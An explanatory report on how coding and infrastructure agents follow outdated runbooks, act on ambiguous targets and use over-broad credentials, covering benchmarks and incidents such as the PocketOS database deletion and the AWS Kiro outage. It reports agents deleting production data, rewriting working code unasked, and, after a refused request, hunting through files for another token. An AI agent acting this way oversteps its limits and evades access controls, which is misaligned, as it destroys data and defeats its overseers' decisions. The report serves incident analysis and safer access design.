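The agents followed the instruction file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%, and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code noticed the conflict, since it reported one in 79 of 80 runs. Its replies treated the code as at fault. One listed four existing files and said their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". However, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration.

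Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the outdated sentence in the file, although neither the task nor the sentence called for a rewrite. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this obedience to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as a user instruction, while the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding a command in a web page. As a side effect, the model also ranks an outdated description of the code above the code itself.

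To test this explanation, they added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting old files. The result fits the explanation but does not rule out others, because a direct order to prefer the code would probably have some effect whatever caused the original behavior. Mohammadi and colleagues had earlier seen agents follow the written standard on every contested decision in 39 trials. They left open whether the cause was the standard's authority, its form or the order in which the agent read things.

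It is uncertain how far this applies to runbooks. An infrastructure agent that finds a runbook through a search tool receives it as tool output, with the same rank as a reading from the live system. On Xu and Wu's account, the agent might then weigh the two more evenly when they contradict each other. But a company can easily raise the runbook's rank, for example by instructing the agent in the system prompt to follow the runbook for each alert.

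The timing of a warning also matters more in production. Claude Code reported the conflicts in its final reply, after it had written the code, but a reviewer can still reject a code change at that point. If an infrastructure agent mentions that the runbook looked out of date only after deleting a database, the warning comes too late to prevent the deletion.

### From code to production

In all of these experiments, the agents worked on copies of code rather than repairing live systems. Most stale paths led to folders that no longer existed, and a wrong step added a few extra calls. The recovery in 130 of 133 runs is therefore a poor guide to how agents would do in production. Recovery depended on the stale step failing, which led the agent to look for the right path. If the old pyflow folder had still held a different group of tests, the agent might have run those, seen them pass and stopped.

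The projects also had tests that could show whether a repair worked. An agent at a shop has no similar test for whether a volume is a spare copy unless someone has built one.

The samples were also narrow. Mehtiyev and colleagues used three lines and two models from one company, and they ask readers to treat the results as evidence about those cases, not as general rates. Xu and Wu, like Mohammadi and colleagues, constructed their conflicts. Their instruction files had never been correct, although an agent cannot tell whether a wrong rule was once right.

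The finding most likely to hold in operations is that agents used the outdated line when their task led them through it and they had no better starting point, because a runbook for an alert is almost by definition a starting point. The agents seldom said where the line had come from.

### The Amazon retail incident of March 2026

Amazon has described one incident in which outdated documentation, passed on by an AI tool, contributed to a failure in its live systems. In March 2026, its retail website had several outages within a week, and the Financial Times reported that AI tools had played a part in some of them. Amazon responded with a public statement on March 11, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026).

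In the statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that they affected its retail systems and not AWS. Amazon does not name the tool or the wiki page, or describe the advice, what the engineer did or how much damage followed. "Inferred" could mean that the tool repeated bad advice from the page or that it drew a wrong conclusion from it.

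Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It says the engineering team made an error, and Amazon's systems allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

Press reports based on internal documents give AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, summarizes reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Tom's Hardware, also citing the Financial Times, adds that the briefing note described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage.

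Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the systems behind Amazon's store, wrote in a note to staff obtained by CNBC that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He said Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

Amazon disputes parts of this coverage. It says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims, and that Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times called the meeting mandatory, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune, while Amazon called it a routine weekly review.

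The published accounts don't show that the engineer who followed the old wiki caused the worst outage of that week, which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Amazon describes the week's incidents as unrelated, and it attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. The headline of Roytburg's article conflates the two incidents.

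Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs and a frequent critic of Amazon, finds the company's defense weak. He argues that, by Amazon's own account, a tool read outdated documents and gave bad advice, and there were too few safeguards to contain the result. His account of what happened is compatible with Amazon's, but they differ on which failure to call the cause. An up-to-date wiki page might have prevented the incident, and so might an engineer who checked the advice or a system that limited the effect of one person's mistake.

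A person carried out the step in this incident. The tool seems to have worked as a copilot, although Roytburg quotes Amazon's statement with the word "agent" where Amazon's page has "AI tool". The incident therefore provides no evidence about agents that themselves have excessive access. It does show that people can't be relied on to catch stale information before acting on a tool's advice. The engineer could have rejected the advice, but may have had no more indication than the tool had that the page was old.

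## What do agents do when an instruction no longer identifies its target?

When a company renames or moves part of its systems, old instructions may no longer identify the thing their author meant. Suppose a runbook says to delete "the old replica" of a database. When an engineer wrote the line, the company had one old replica and everyone on the team knew which it was. Two migrations later, three machines might fit the description, or the only one that fits might be the wrong one.

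### How an exact instruction loses its target

A name can come to refer to a different object even though the instruction that uses it hasn't changed. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes a scenario with two agents and one virtual machine, a software-defined computer in a provider's data center. Agent A is trying to destroy the machine permanently, while agent B is trying to destroy it and create a replacement. If B destroys it first, A's request fails because the machine no longer exists. A keeps retrying, and once B has created the replacement, A destroys that instead. Over months, a line in a runbook can also come to refer to a different object.

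Some commands don't name a target and act on whatever the connection currently points to. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks such as cleaning up a staging database full of old test data. Valkey, one of the database systems they used, has a FLUSHDB command that empties the currently selected database. Production data was in database 0, where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that permanently lost protected data, the agent ran FLUSHDB to clear staging and emptied production. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this layout, but it shows how a runbook step that was safe under one default connection could become destructive under another.

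The same researchers describe a real case from February 2026, when a coding agent was working on a migration for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. It ran "terraform destroy" with an outdated state file, which deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. This case involved an outdated Terraform record rather than an outdated procedure written for the agent.

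The link between stale runbooks and ambiguous targets is an inference, because the benchmark with the most direct evidence varies how clearly an instruction identifies its target, not how old the instruction is. But an agent that reads "the old replica" faces the same choice whether the author was vague or the system changed after the instruction was written.

### How UnderSpecBench works

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced this benchmark, UnderSpecBench. It contains 69 families of DevOps (software development and operations) tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of code, rolling back a release in staging or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behavior of a tool.

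For each family they wrote one fully explicit instruction, then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The variants differ along three axes:

- Intent has four levels, from an explicit statement of the action to wording that leaves the agent to judge what the user wants.
- Target also has four levels. The clearest gives the object's full, unique name, while the vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" or "the stale config", which fit several objects.
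- Blast radius has two levels. The instruction places the operation either on a contained, low-impact system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action never change, so any difference in behavior comes from the wording.

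Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of harness and model. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and ran the first two again in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. They switched off all confirmations, so the agents could run any command without approval.

A program scored each run by comparing the system before and after it and checking the logs of what the agent had done. It used three measures:

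- Safe Success means that the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing beyond it.
- Wrong Target means that the agent acted on some other object.
- OverScope means that the agent did more than the task required, for instance by using a broader or more destructive command than necessary, even on the correct object.

A run can count as both Wrong Target and OverScope.

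### A vague target did the most damage

The table gives shares of the runs in which an agent acted, pooled across the five pairings.

| Instruction | Safe Success | Wrong Target | OverScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Small blast radius | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
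| Large blast radius | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

When the target was vaguest, the agents typically inferred a plausible object from their surroundings and acted on it without confirming. Vague intent did less harm than vague targets, which Ji and colleagues attribute to agents being able to work out the action when the object is unique. Even when the target had a unique name, the agents went further than the task required in nearly a third of runs.

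The agent acted on the wrong target, exceeded the scope or did both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the pairing. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, but the introduction correctly limits it to runs in which the agent acted.

Signs of a larger blast radius barely affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or production one. Ji and colleagues note that this axis is a weaker test than the others because it has only two levels, but the difference was no more than five percentage points in any pairing.

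The type of system mattered more. OverScope, which the paper defines as a share of all runs, was highest on the two types closest to an infrastructure agent's daily work. It reached 59.8% on tasks that involved deployment and traffic, and 77.2% on tasks that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven types. A change to traffic routing or a resource quota goes through a mechanism that many services share, whereas deleting a branch of code affects only that branch. The 77.2% figure is rough, because the paper lists seven task families of this type in one place and mentions only three in another.

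### What makes an agent ask

Agents that did not act sometimes asked the user a question, but the rate varied widely by model. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4. The harness also had an effect. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, though they did not test this. Agents rarely refused outright, doing so in at most 2.5% of runs for any pairing of model and harness.

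The agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but a larger blast radius made little difference. Ji and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can see. If three failed workspaces match a description, the obvious question is which one the user means. A reference to production signals danger but doesn't make the instruction ambiguous, so the agent has nothing to ask about.

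### Do newer models do better?

The UnderSpecBench figures come from small or mid-2026 models in a demanding setup. Ji and colleagues replaced heavy services, such as the one that manages groups of servers, with simulations. Nobody was available to approve commands, and real operators might have had other information that identified the target.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 general computer tasks. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 27.8% when the context was ambiguous, for example about which data source to use, and to 19.4% when that information was missing. Most of these failures were unfinished tasks, and the agents still obeyed the task's restrictions in about 92% of runs. But on three of the four harnesses, they asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with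 incomplete or ambiguous instructions, compared with 26.6% on the fourth.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 publicly reported incidents in which agents had caused harm in real use. The most common cause, in 23 of them, was an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, file path or recipient. Publicized incidents are not a representative sample, so this is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

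The researchers then rebuilt many incidents offline, each in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blamed and one without it. In the ten wrong-target replications, five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions with the hazard and in none without it.

Wang and colleagues also ran ten replications of destructive incidents in two commercial harnesses, three times each, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Neither agent repeated the deletion with an old Terraform state file, and both asked for permission in the rebuilt Replit code freeze. They caused harm in only one of the ten replications, but did so in every run. In that replication, the agent copies placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. The copies pass the check that the user specified, so the deletion appears safe. The same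 models caused harm about as often on these ten replications in the researchers' own harness, so the commercial harnesses do not explain the low number of failures.

The clean result for the state file is encouraging, but it comes from only three sessions per product. Public reports also seldom include the conversation and command output that led an agent to the harmful step, so a replication may leave out whatever caused the agent to choose the wrong target.

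### Harmful changes during live repairs

In benchmarks of live incident repair, the agent has to find the fault itself. Some of these benchmarks record whether the agent changes things unrelated to the fault, but they do not vary how clearly an instruction names its target.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials on 20 tasks with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 448 trials, or about 15%, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. Of the 439 of these with a detailed record, 261 involved a setting in a different subsystem from the fault. The agents could not see the checks, so some of these changes may have been reasonable attempts at a repair. The best results came from agents that made the repair and then left it alone. In 329 trials, the agent carried out every step of the correct repair but still failed a safety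 check, most often because it later changed a setting to an unsafe value.

Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a set of database faults. Human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of its scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a running system for 90 minutes while about sixty faults appeared, many at the same time. One simple agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna made 34.9% of its interventions outside the area affected by the incident. Several other agents made no such interventions, but agents in general intervened rarely and repaired at most 2.3% of the faults in time. No agent attempted an explicitly forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets.

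*InfraBench* (2026) also reports three destructive operations on files in logs from 515 trials, including the deletion of a live database replica's data. Reviewers may have missed others.

### Why "orders-db-old" would not prompt a question

The shop's runbook line, "Delete the volume 'orders-db-old'", would rank as perfectly clear on UnderSpecBench's target axis because it gives a full name that exactly one volume has. An agent that lists the volumes to check would find a single match. The benchmark's results for unique targets offer little reassurance here, because its unique names always referred to the object the user meant.

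An agent that asks only when a description fits several objects would therefore delete the live database without asking. The shop might have been safer if the team had left behind both "orders-db-old-1" and "orders-db-old-2". A model inclined to ask about unclear targets might then have stopped to find out which one the runbook referred to, though a model like DeepSeek-v4 would probably have picked one.

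The agent could still discover that the volume was receiving thousands of writes a minute, but it might not treat this as a reason to stop. Wang and colleagues reviewed 164 harmful sessions from two models. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard, although in 64 of them it had already read output that revealed the hazard.

They also tried adding notes to the output in replications where the models had repeatedly caused harm. When a note stated only the relevant fact, the models still caused harm in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it also stated the consequence, the rate fell to 1 in 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6 but remained as high as 62% for other models. For the shop, "this volume is receiving writes" would probably be a weaker warning than "this volume is receiving writes, and deleting it will destroy customers' orders". To write the second warning, someone would have to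 know that the volume was live.

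## How do old and over-broad API keys turn a mistake into an outage?

An agent that picks the wrong volume can delete it only if it has a credential that permits deletion. In many companies, an engineer has left such a credential in a file after using it for another job.

### How a key outlives its job

Suppose an engineer at the online shop wrote a nightly backup job two years before the migration. The job copies each database to a new volume and deletes the oldest copy, so its API key needs permission to read volumes, create them and delete those whose names begin with "backup". Working out that list takes time, because whenever a permission is missing, the job stops with an error and the engineer has to find it, add it and run the job again. A key that permits everything works the first time, and the job behaves the same with either key.

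The engineer puts the key in the job's configuration file and keeps a copy on a laptop for testing. The engineer also pastes it into a runbook so that colleagues can run the backup by hand when the job fails, and nobody keeps a list of the three copies.

A year later, the shop switches to the cloud provider's own backup service and turns the job off, but the key still works. Revoking it would take a minute, but some other program may have come to depend on it, and the surest way to find out is to revoke it and see what breaks. An unused key produces no errors, so leaving it alone causes no visible problems, and outdated runbooks stay in place for the same reason.

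The key can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. If it covers the whole account, it covers every database the shop adds later. Before the migration, anyone with the key could delete a spare copy called "orders-db-old". That volume now holds the live orders, so the same permission is enough to destroy them.

### What changes when an agent can read the files

Forgotten keys were a risk long before agents, mostly because an attacker might find them. Engineers also find them, but an engineer who gets a permission error will often ask a colleague for access, and may hesitate to use an unfamiliar key from someone else's script.

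An agent with a command line can search thousands of files for words such as "token" or "secret" in seconds. Opening files is a normal part of its work, so the search doesn't look unusual. A key is normally a random string that doesn't show what it permits, and the simplest way to find out is to send a request with it.

The agent may also finish before anyone notices the mistake. According to a commentary on the PocketOS case published by O'Reilly, a technical publisher, a person would have made the same mistakes much more slowly and might have recognized the problem partway through. The commentary describes AI mainly as an amplifier of existing weaknesses, in this case a broad, unexpired key kept on disk.

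### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. It hosted its database on the cloud platform Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's agent mainly writes software, but deleting a storage volume is an infrastructure operation.

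Two first-hand accounts exist. Crane wrote his the day after the deletion, while his customers were still without their data. Railway's is a company blog post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. They agree on most of the sequence:

1. The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment.
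2. It ran into a "credential mismatch". Neither account explains what was mismatched, and neither says that a credential had expired.
3. The agent chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. To carry out the deletion, it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Abdelwahab, this was a long-lived token stored on the user's machine.
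5. It sent one delete request to Railway's API. The token was valid, and Railway ran the deletion immediately.
6. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared with it, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He did not know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had known.

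The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect vehicles, and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

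### When it happened and what came back

Reports differ on both points. Crane writes that Railway promoted a product on April 23, "the day before our incident", which puts the deletion on Friday, April 24, 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* give the same date. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated April 27. By then the story had spread and the data was back.

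The OECD entry also reports significant data loss, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. This matches Crane's post, which says that after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. But *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a later message from Crane, dated April 27, in which he says Railway's chief executive told him the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane, who had publicly attacked Railway two days earlier, thanked God for the recovery, but only Railway says that it was complete.

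The data survived because the backups still existed. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He does not specify which copy Railway used. The wait was long partly because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket, as Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing at Railway, told Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

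PocketOS had an outage of more than a day and a three-month gap in its records, but apparently no permanent loss. It was lucky in its choice of supplier, since the largest cloud providers, according to the O'Reilly commentary, do not keep spare copies to protect customers who send a valid delete request by mistake.

### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and most press coverage featured its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane treats the reply as the agent "on the record".

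The agent's explanation is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, explains that the model could list the rules it had broken because they were in its input, and that it would produce a plausible confession to almost anything if prompted the right way. The explanation may still be correct. The request is consistent with the agent believing it was deleting a staging volume, but also with many other mistaken beliefs.

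The reply quotes one of the agent's rules, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. That is narrower than the headlines suggest, because git is the program that keeps the history of a project's code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Crane's project also had its own rules, which he does not quote, so the agent may have broken one that applied more directly.

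### Who was to blame

Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Railway accepts part of this. Critics of Railway and critics of PocketOS agree with some of his complaints and reject others.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Crane's token had account scope, the widest available. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

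He also writes that "the right scope existed", which is doubtful. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a project token and found no way to limit it to particular actions. Even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment, so one for managing production domains could also delete production volumes. A staging token would have stopped the agent, but it could not have managed production domains. Railway did have some scopes, contrary to Crane's claim, but he was right that he could not have made a token just for domains.

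**Confirmation.** Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF and the O'Reilly commentary disagree, arguing that APIs exist so that programs can work without anyone present, and that a provider can reasonably assume a request with a valid credential is intentional. A delay protects the data without making a nightly job wait for a person to confirm. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API did not until Railway changed it that week.

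Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane thinks it is misleading to call such copies backups, while The Daily WTF blames him for not reading the documentation and for keeping his data and its backups with one company. The Daily WTF also takes the three-month-old copy as a sign that PocketOS had once made separate backups and then stopped.

Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. The Daily WTF answers that Cursor's documentation is explicit about the guardrails' limits. For tools from other companies, the protection is asking a person to approve each action, and users can switch that off. But Crane's agent sent the request with curl, a general-purpose program for calling web addresses, rather than with a packaged Railway tool. Crane does not say whether anyone had to approve the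 command, or whether he had turned approvals off.

Bedell told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. According to Crane, the agent found the token by searching, and nobody had granted it. A list of the credentials a company had assigned to its agents would therefore not have shown everything this agent could do.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents instead use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and issues temporary credentials. He claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. That may be true, but an agent with a command line and a token on disk can still call the older API, as the agent at PocketOS did.

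ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes two security executives, one from Check Point and one from Keeper Security, who describe the incident as a problem of identity and access. Both companies sell products for managing such risks. Darren Guccione of Keeper calls it "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". His conclusion fits the facts, although he bases it partly on the agent's confession.

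### A refused request can start a search for another key

Most of this argument is about what happened after the agent had a working token, but how the agent got the token is at least as important for anyone designing an agent's access.

According to the O'Reilly commentary, the agent had a credential that limited what it could do, so it "went looking for a better token" and found one. The writer adds, without giving details, that the same thing recently happened to a client. Crane says the agent first decided to delete the volume and then looked for a token that would let it. In both accounts, the trouble began with a credential that did not work, and the agent did not stop or ask.

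In the agent loop, the model receives a refusal in the same way as an error about a missing file or a misspelled command, and it responds by proposing another command. For most errors, users want the agent to try a different approach. An error such as "access denied" calls for a different reaction, because it may mean that somebody decided the agent should not take that action. But it may also mean that somebody mistyped a setting, and the message is often the same in both cases.

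At the shop, this could defeat the sensible precaution of giving the agent its own read-only identity, because the agent could also use any other credential it could reach. Suppose the agent follows the stale runbook, and the storage system rejects its request to delete "orders-db-old". The agent then searches the files it can open and finds the old backup job's key, perhaps in the same runbook collection it uses for guidance. It repeats the request with that key, and the storage system deletes the volume.

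Changing or revoking a key can set off the same sequence. If an administrator replaces the agent's key but forgets to update its configuration, the agent gets errors on work that it did the day before. Security guidance generally favors replacing keys regularly, and rightly, but if a company replaces some keys and leaves others accessible, an agent whose own key fails may search for another and find one.

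The O'Reilly commentary suggests running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can see only some of the files, but notes that this makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that cannot open the configuration files cannot repair a mistake in them. Taking the keys out of the files restricts the agent less, because it can still read everything else.

### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption of December 2025

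The agent at PocketOS had to find its access, whereas the agent in an earlier incident at AWS appears to have had too much access from the start.

In mid-December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times later reported on the incident, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire, these sources described a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The sources said Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

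Cloud engineers often build systems from written definitions, so they can delete a broken environment and create a fresh one. This can be the quickest repair in staging, but in production customers lose the service until the new copy works.

In a public statement, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and called the interruption brief and extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer was affected, in one of 39 regions (in mainland China, according to GeekWire), and no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action, but the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, The Decoder reports.

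The two versions could both be right if the agent chose a drastic repair and the role permitted it. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and by calling the involvement of an AI tool a "coincidence," it concedes that one was involved. The newspaper's sources also describe a problem with permissions. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, they said that AI tools had the same permissions as human workers.

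Amazon and the sources disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. That is true of the role, but it doesn't explain why anyone would use the role to delete a working environment, which the sources attribute to Kiro's decision. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the role. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the internal review. The sources are also the only evidence for how long the outage lasted.

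The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which suggests it thought a second person's approval had been missing. The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

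### How an agent inherits an engineer's permissions

The "role" in Amazon's phrase is a named set of AWS permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Commonly, an engineer logs in and takes on a role, and the login program stores the resulting credential on the engineer's computer. The credential may go into a file in the engineer's home folder or into environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to every program started from the same terminal.

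AWS's command-line tool looks in these places automatically, so engineers don't have to supply a credential with each command. If the engineer starts an agent from that terminal, the tool finds the credential and attaches it to the agent's commands too. The agent can therefore use the credential without anyone giving it one and without the model seeing it. Published accounts don't describe how Kiro was connected in December, but coding agents usually get their user's role this way.

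Companies give engineers broad roles partly for emergencies. Someone on call at night may need to delete a damaged environment, so the role should allow it. The permission does no harm at other times because the engineer knows the environment is in use and doesn't want to rebuild it. An agent that inherits the role gets the permission without that knowledge, so deletion is one of several repairs available to it, even for a minor fault.

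Approval prompts are supposed to fill this gap, and Amazon stresses that Kiro has them. But an engineer who has approved fifty harmless commands may stop reading the prompts or switch them off. After Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database, the developer Alexey Grigorev wrote that he had treated Terraform's commands for planning, applying and destroying changes "as something that could be delegated", and that this removed the last layer of safety. Grigorev then added backups in more places, a daily test that they could be restored, and deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. According to Chandler, none of these precautions changed the agent.

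In both the December incident and the PocketOS deletion, the owners learned what a credential permitted only after an agent had used it. Crane had "no idea" that his domain token could delete a volume, and the AWS engineer's role was broader "than expected". A company can check a credential's permissions at any time, but it has little reason to do so until something goes wrong.

### How common such damage is

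Published statistics are of little help with this question. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That count covers much more than infrastructure, and it does not show how many cases caused damage or how many involved an agent using a key that nobody had meant to give it.

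Security companies suggest that the problem is widespread. Aaron Rose of Check Point told ITPro that many more incidents like the one at PocketOS are happening unnoticed in large companies, but he gave no number. Ping Identity, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, found that many businesses adopt agents faster than they can secure them. Both firms profit if customers believe the problem is widespread. They may still be right, because a company that quietly recovers its data has no reason to publish what happened.

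### Neither incident involved a stale runbook

Nobody has reported that the agent at PocketOS or the one at AWS was following outdated guidance. Crane describes an agent that improvised, and the Financial Times' sources say Kiro worked out its own remedy. Up-to-date runbooks would probably have made no difference in either case, unless one had included instructions for handling a mismatched credential.

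Two other incidents come closer to combining outdated information with excessive access. In Amazon's March 2026 retail incident, the bad advice came from an old wiki page, but an engineer carried out the step, and Amazon has not said that anyone's credential was too broad. At DataTalks.Club, an agent acted by itself and had access that let it destroy production, but the outdated item was a Terraform record, not a runbook.

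The risk of an agent following a stale runbook with an over-broad key is therefore still inferred from two problems that have occurred separately. The combination could also have happened without anyone recognizing it, because incident reports usually include the command and the credential but seldom list the documents the agent had retrieved. The agent's own messages may not reveal the runbook's role either, since the coding agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested seldom mentioned the file that had misled them.

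## How do scoped, short-lived credentials work?

The agent at PocketOS could delete a production volume because someone had left a long-lived token, with access to the whole account, in a file. A company can avoid keeping such tokens by running an issuing service, a program that creates a credential when an agent needs one, limits it to the task and gives it an expiry time.

### One credential, from request to expiry

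Suppose the online shop has 120 volumes, and its agent wants to free space by deleting a retired backup called "backup-0417". With an issuing service in place, the deletion takes six steps:

1. The agent's runtime, which is the harness and the machine it runs on, proves its identity. It sends the issuing service a signed statement from the platform that started it, identifying it as the shop's storage agent.
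2. The issuing service verifies the signature and checks the shop's policy. The policy determines whether the storage agent may delete this volume, and whether a person has to approve the deletion first.
3. The issuing service returns a token that permits reading and deleting "backup-0417" for the next 15 minutes.
4. It also logs the issue, including which agent asked, what the token permits and when it expires.
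5. The harness attaches the token to the delete request. The storage system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers this action on this volume. It then deletes the volume.
6. After 15 minutes, the storage system refuses the token. Nobody has to remember to revoke it.

The model never needs to see the token.

The shop can use the log from step 4 to match each deletion to an earlier request for permission. If the harness also logged the titles of the runbook pages the agent had retrieved, the log could show which document preceded the deletion, a detail most incident reports lack.

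### Why the agent needs no stored secret

Programs often prove their identity with a secret stored in a file, which is how the shop's backup key ended up in three places. The signed statement in step 1 replaces that secret. A cloud provider knows which virtual machines it started and for which customer, so it can give a machine a signed statement of its identity on request. The signing key stays with the provider, and the statement soon expires.

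An agent that searches the shop's files therefore won't find a credential of its own that will still work next month. But the token stays in the harness's memory for 15 minutes, and anyone who copies it in that time can usually use it.

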